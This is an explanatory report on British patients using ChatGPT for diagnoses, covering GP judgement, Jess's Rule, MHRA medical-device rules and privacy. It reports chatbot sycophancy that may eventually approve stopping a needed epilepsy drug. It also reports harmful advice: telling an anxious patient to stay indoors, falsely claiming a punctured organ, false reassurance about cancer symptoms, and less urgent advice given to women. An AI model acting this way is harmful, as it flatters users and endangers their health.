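Gamwell and Bannon both asked ChatGPT for alternatives to their doctors' diagnoses. A model inclined to agree with users would have encouraged them to keep looking, which turned out to be right, but it would also have encouraged someone whose doctors had already found the correct illness. Gamwell and Bannon then had tests that could have proved ChatGPT wrong, whereas Wan was following its advice without telling her doctor.

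Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy compared with GPT-4o. The company also promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. Testing those safeguards on medical questions would mean following a long conversation in which a patient keeps asking for permission to stop a drug she needs, and recording whether the model eventually agrees.

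## How doctors and regulators treat a patient's chatbot suggestion

Bowen Wan reduced her epilepsy drug without telling her doctor, while Tesoriere took ChatGPT's suggestion to her GP before acting on it. A GP who is brought such a suggestion has about ten minutes to decide whether to examine the patient, order a test, make a referral or explain why the suggestion is probably wrong.

### What the GP has to judge

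A chatbot's list of diseases is of little use to a GP who doesn't know what the patient typed. If the patient left out a new medication, the whole list may be wrong. The GP therefore has to take the history again, then look for the sign that best distinguishes the suggested disease from more common ones. For hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP), that means checking the legs for stiffness and overactive reflexes, which takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing.

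Sometimes the symptoms justify a referral regardless of what a chatbot suggests. Tesoriere reported incontinence, numbness below the navel and an inability to walk. Spinal cord damage can cause all of these, so even a GP who had never heard of HSP could have sent her to a neurologist. But a neurologist had just attributed her symptoms to anxiety and trauma. ChatGPT's suggestion gave the GP a specific reason to question that conclusion.

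A test is worth ordering if the result would change the patient's care and the disease is likely enough that a positive result would be useful evidence. Suppose a chatbot suggests lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, to 1,000 tired women, and two of them have it. An antibody test is positive in both, but also in 5% of the others, or about 50 women. A woman with a positive result would have only about a 4% chance of having lupus. These figures are invented, but the real test does produce many false positives.

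The blood test is cheap, but those 50 women may need to see a specialist to rule out lupus. They wait and worry, and their appointments leave fewer for other patients. If the GP tested only women who also had a facial rash and swollen joints, and one in ten of them had lupus, a positive result would be right more than two thirds of the time.

When a disease is dangerous enough, the NHS accepts that many patients referred for it won't have it. English guidelines generally recommend an urgent cancer referral once a patient's symptoms suggest a risk of about 3%, which means about 97 of every 100 patients referred at that threshold don't have cancer. A GP therefore can't dismiss a chatbot's suggestion just because it is probably wrong.

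### What British GPs and the NHS say

There is little systematic evidence on how British GPs handle these consultations, so most accounts come from individual doctors. Rebeccah Tomlinson, the Cardiff GP who commented on Tesoriere's case, was fairly welcoming. Garcha (2026), also a GP, is more worried in *Patients are using ChatGPT and AI to self-treat depression*. Garcha sees at least one patient a day who has consulted a chatbot or search engine about a health problem.

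ChatGPT told one of Garcha's patients, who had anxiety, to avoid going outside and to limit personal interactions completely. The patient stayed at home for almost three months, and Garcha found out only after following up a missed appointment. The advice, if reported accurately, was close to the opposite of standard treatment, which helps people gradually face what they fear. Garcha is also chief medical officer of Flow Neuroscience, which sells a treatment for depression, and so has a commercial interest in steering patients away from chatbots.

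The Royal College of GPs (RCGP), the family doctors' professional body, is mainly concerned about people who never reach a GP. In a UK poll, about a fifth of chatbot users said they had decided against seeking a consultation because of something a chatbot told them (Health Tech World, *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI*). The poll doesn't show how many of them needed a doctor. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, the college's president, called the prospect of AI replacing GP appointments "highly concerning". According to Pharmacy Business, she stressed that AI can't examine patients or fully interpret their medical histories.

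In the same poll, 37% of respondents supported giving AI a part in clinical decisions and 38% opposed it. Opposition was stronger among people aged 18 to 24 (49%) than among those over 65 (36%), although young people are among the keenest users of chatbots. They may be happy to consult a chatbot themselves but still want a doctor to make the decision.

In *Digital harms are a modern determinant of health*, the RCGP calls for clearer standards for online health information, pressure on platforms to favour reliable sources, and better public understanding of the limits of AI advice. These proposals would do little to help a GP respond to a patient who brings in a chatbot's suggestion. Tan, the Australian GP, argues that doctors should take a more active role by helping patients use AI well while campaigning for safeguards.

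NHS England and the health department are encouraging technology companies to train their models on verified health information, according to *Health Education*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2026). The chatbot planned for the NHS app would base its answers on NHS advice and the patient's records, Bogdanovic reports in an article for Policy Connect, a think tank. It would then prompt the patient to book an appointment if she needed one.

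An NHS chatbot built on a language model could invent things or repeat a mistaken diagnosis of anxiety from the patient's records. Bogdanovic is therefore too optimistic in expecting an official chatbot to avoid the problems of misinformation and lack of regulation.

### Reopening a diagnosis without AI

Patients can also ask the NHS to reconsider a diagnosis without consulting a chatbot first. Two of the three main ways to do this are English schemes that don't cover Wales, where Tesoriere lives.

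| | When it applies | What should happen | Applies in Wales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jess's Rule | Third GP visit with the same or worsening symptoms and no firm diagnosis | The GP thinks again | No |
| Second opinion | The patient asks for one | Another doctor reviews the case | Yes, but with no legal right to one |
| Martha's Rule | A hospital patient is getting worse | A separate team reviews the patient urgently | No, though some Welsh hospitals run a similar scheme |

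Jess's Rule is named after Jessica Brady, a 27-year-old engineer who contacted her GP practice about 20 times in the months before doctors found she had advanced cancer. She died in December 2020. The government and NHS England introduced the rule in September 2025, with the RCGP's support. At the third visit, a GP should consider seeing the patient in person, examining them, rereading their notes, ordering tests, asking a colleague or referring them. The rule is guidance, so GPs are not legally required to follow it.

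When the government launched the rule, it cited research showing that half of 16- to 24-year-olds with cancer had needed three or more contacts with a GP practice before their diagnosis, compared with one in five patients of all ages. That shows why young adults might need such a rule, but there is no good evidence yet that it has led to earlier diagnoses. Its effect will be hard to measure because it began everywhere in England at the same time, so no English practices without it are available for comparison.

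The rule came a month after Tesoriere's diagnosis, and it might not have helped her even in England. Hospital doctors made many of the decisions she describes, and when visits are split between different hospitals and a GP practice, the third can go unnoticed unless somebody keeps count. A GP might also have considered anxiety a firm diagnosis, though her worsening symptoms should still have prompted a rethink.

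Asking for a second opinion suits a case like Tesoriere's better. Patients in England and Wales have no legal right to one, but the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, expects doctors to respect a patient's right to seek one. But the second doctor usually reads the first one's notes and may repeat the same mistake. Tesoriere's visit to her GP was much like a second opinion on the neurologist's conclusion.

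Martha's Rule is for hospital emergencies. It lets patients, relatives and staff in English acute hospitals call a separate critical care team at any hour. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, aged 13, after her parents' concerns had gone unheeded. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. NHS England counted nearly 5,000 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, of which 241 led to potentially life-saving treatment, such as a move to intensive care.

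That is about one call in 20, a good result for so little effort, although staff might have noticed some of those patients anyway. The rule helps much less when an illness develops over years. Some Welsh hospitals have a similar service, Call 4 Concern, but it is also for patients who are getting worse quickly.

Jess's Rule and second opinions give a doctor a reason to think again, but a new idea has to come from elsewhere, such as a chatbot. Since a chatbot can't make a doctor consider its suggestion, a patient in England could take it to her third appointment, when Jess's Rule applies, and ask which findings count for or against it.

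### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

No British regulator had to approve ChatGPT before Tesoriere asked it about her symptoms. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's intention is what it states on the label, in the instructions and in its promotional material.

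The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces these regulations, applied them to chatbots in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims. It probably is one if the developer adapts it for medicine or claims that people can use it for a medical purpose.

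In two examples from the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the maker's claims determine whether an AI program that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient is a medical device. It isn't one if the maker sells it as a way to save paperwork, but the identical program is if the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The MHRA adds that a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't help a maker that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website.

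Makers of low-risk medical devices can declare for themselves that they meet the requirements, but an independent body must check the clinical evidence for riskier ones, according to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), background to an MHRA consultation. After launch, the maker must monitor the device's safety and report serious incidents to the MHRA. These rules don't apply to a general chatbot. If ChatGPT wrongly reassured a British user who had trouble swallowing, as Warren Tierney says it did in Ireland, the regulations would not require OpenAI to report it.

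In January 2026, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT Health, its product built for health questions, would not be available in the UK or the EU until it had dealt with additional compliance measures (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*). British users could still paste their blood results into ordinary ChatGPT, which people were already using for health questions.

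Ministers accepted this position. Ahmed (2026), in *Mental Health*, told Parliament on 5 January that publicly available AI applications outside the NHS, such as ChatGPT, "are not regulated as medical technologies". Two weeks later Ahmed added that general-purpose AI might instead come under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, and that the government had asked Ofcom to use its existing powers. The Act offers weak protection against a wrong diagnosis, because for adults its duties mainly concern illegal content, and it isn't illegal for a chatbot to misdiagnose an illness.

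There is a reasonable argument for judging software by its stated purpose. People also look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, so a regulator that classified products by how people use them would have to treat those as medical devices too. But a chatbot can prompt a user for her age, take account of her test results and advise her whether to see a doctor, which an encyclopaedia can't do. The stated purpose also becomes less informative once a company knows that tens of millions of people use its product for something else.

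The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on changing the rules. It reported a year later, after taking evidence from more than 12,000 people. The commission proposed authorising new AI models in stages, so that they would first work under close supervision, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also proposed letting the public look up a device's safety record.

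The most important proposal for chatbots is a clearer definition of a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also wanted fines for makers that break the rules and closer scrutiny of some products that makers now declare low-risk. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a call, so this figure doesn't measure public opinion.

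The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as the MHRA recorded in *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them doesn't change the law, and a clearer definition could exclude ChatGPT as easily as include it. Much of the commission's plan concerns devices that hospitals and GPs use, so that part wouldn't cover a patient using a general chatbot at home.

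### OpenAI's disclaimers and its success stories

According to RACGP, OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a way to "navigate everyday questions and understand patterns over time" and says it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's service terms contained a similar disclaimer for ChatGPT as a whole. Yet the company also published the stories of Aten and of Lauren Bannon, who credits ChatGPT with saving her life.

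Doctors ordered the tests and made the diagnoses in both cases, so the stories don't strictly contradict the disclaimers, and OpenAI can fairly say that ChatGPT supported medical care. But the title of Bannon's story, *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT*, encourages readers to turn to the chatbot when their doctors have failed, and many will do so in the hope of a diagnosis.

It is unclear whether such a story could make ChatGPT a medical device in Britain. The MHRA counts websites as promotional material and tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present a product. But its 2026 guidance concerns software for summarising consultations, and one customer's experience is a weaker claim than a company's statement that its product diagnoses disease. The MHRA has also described ChatGPT as a general tool. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using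 AI and social media* quotes Ed Middleton, the agency's director of strategy, as saying that chatbots like it "can be helpful for general information".

OpenAI's stated purpose could matter in court as well. A British patient harmed by a chatbot might bring a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. Outer Temple Chambers, a group of barristers, says the first question is whether AI counts as a "product". The courts haven't settled this, and the lawsuits against OpenAI in California won't, because they depend on American law.

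### The case for using a chatbot

A woman whose doctors keep telling her she has anxiety has few cheap ways to get another opinion. A private specialist can cost hundreds of pounds, and Jess's Rule works only if her GP applies it. A chatbot is free, isn't limited to a ten-minute appointment, and can suggest a specific disease for her to ask about. A doctor can often rule out a wrong suggestion in one appointment, but a missed disease may go untreated for years.

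Chatbots can also help with more ordinary decisions. BBC's *Should you really trust health advice from an AI chatbot?* (2026) describes Abi, a woman from Manchester with health anxiety who thought she had a urinary infection. ChatGPT suggested she see a pharmacist, who gave her an antibiotic after a consultation. She liked getting treatment without worrying about "taking up NHS time". Such help is less newsworthy than the discovery of a rare disease, but it may matter more to the NHS.

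Bogdanovic says doctors often ignore what women from ethnic minorities tell them, and argues that chatbots may help patients avoid such prejudice. This is plausible because a chatbot can respond only to what a user reveals. But several models have given women less urgent advice than men with the same symptoms. People without a smartphone, a good internet connection or confidence in written English may benefit least from chatbots, and some of them are also people doctors overlook.

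### False alarms, false reassurance and privacy

Abi fell on a hike in January 2026 and hit her back on a rock, and the pressure spread to her stomach. ChatGPT told her that she had punctured an organ and must go to A&E straight away. She waited three hours in A&E, the pain eased and she went home. The advice to go was defensible, since a hard blow to the back can injure a kidney, but ChatGPT should not have told her that she had punctured an organ, because nobody could know that without examining her.

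False reassurance is harder for doctors to correct because the patient may never come. Bogdanovic reports that in The Eve Appeal's survey, a quarter of the women who had asked ChatGPT about gynaecological concerns felt reassured and chose not to see a doctor. Only 9% of the roughly 2,000 women surveyed had asked it, so the group was at most about 45 women, and the survey doesn't show whether any of them was ill. But in the charity's tests, ChatGPT had failed to recognise possible symptoms of ovarian and vulval cancer and treated them as irritable bowel syndrome.

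Chatbots may be particularly bad for people who do have health anxiety. Checking symptoms and asking for reassurance bring brief relief but tend to keep the anxiety going over time, and a chatbot will answer as often as someone asks. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, lists "hypochondria spirals" among the risks. Continuing to search may help a woman wrongly diagnosed with anxiety but harm one whose diagnosis is correct, and a woman can't tell from her worry alone which case is hers.

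Telling a chatbot about symptoms carries a privacy risk, even when its advice is good. Tesoriere told ChatGPT about her incontinence, which many people would hesitate to mention to a friend. A GP has a duty to keep such information confidential. OpenAI doesn't have that duty, though it must follow British data protection law, which has stricter rules for health information. By default, OpenAI can use conversations on personal ChatGPT accounts to train its models, but users can switch this off.

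Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it immediately. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep deleted chats for several months. ChatGPT Health encrypts its data and stores it separately, and OpenAI doesn't use that data to train its public models, according to Athni. But connecting full medical records gives the company far more information than typing a list of symptoms. A chatbot doesn't need a patient's name, address or NHS number to suggest a diagnosis, so she can reduce the risk by removing them from anything she pastes in.
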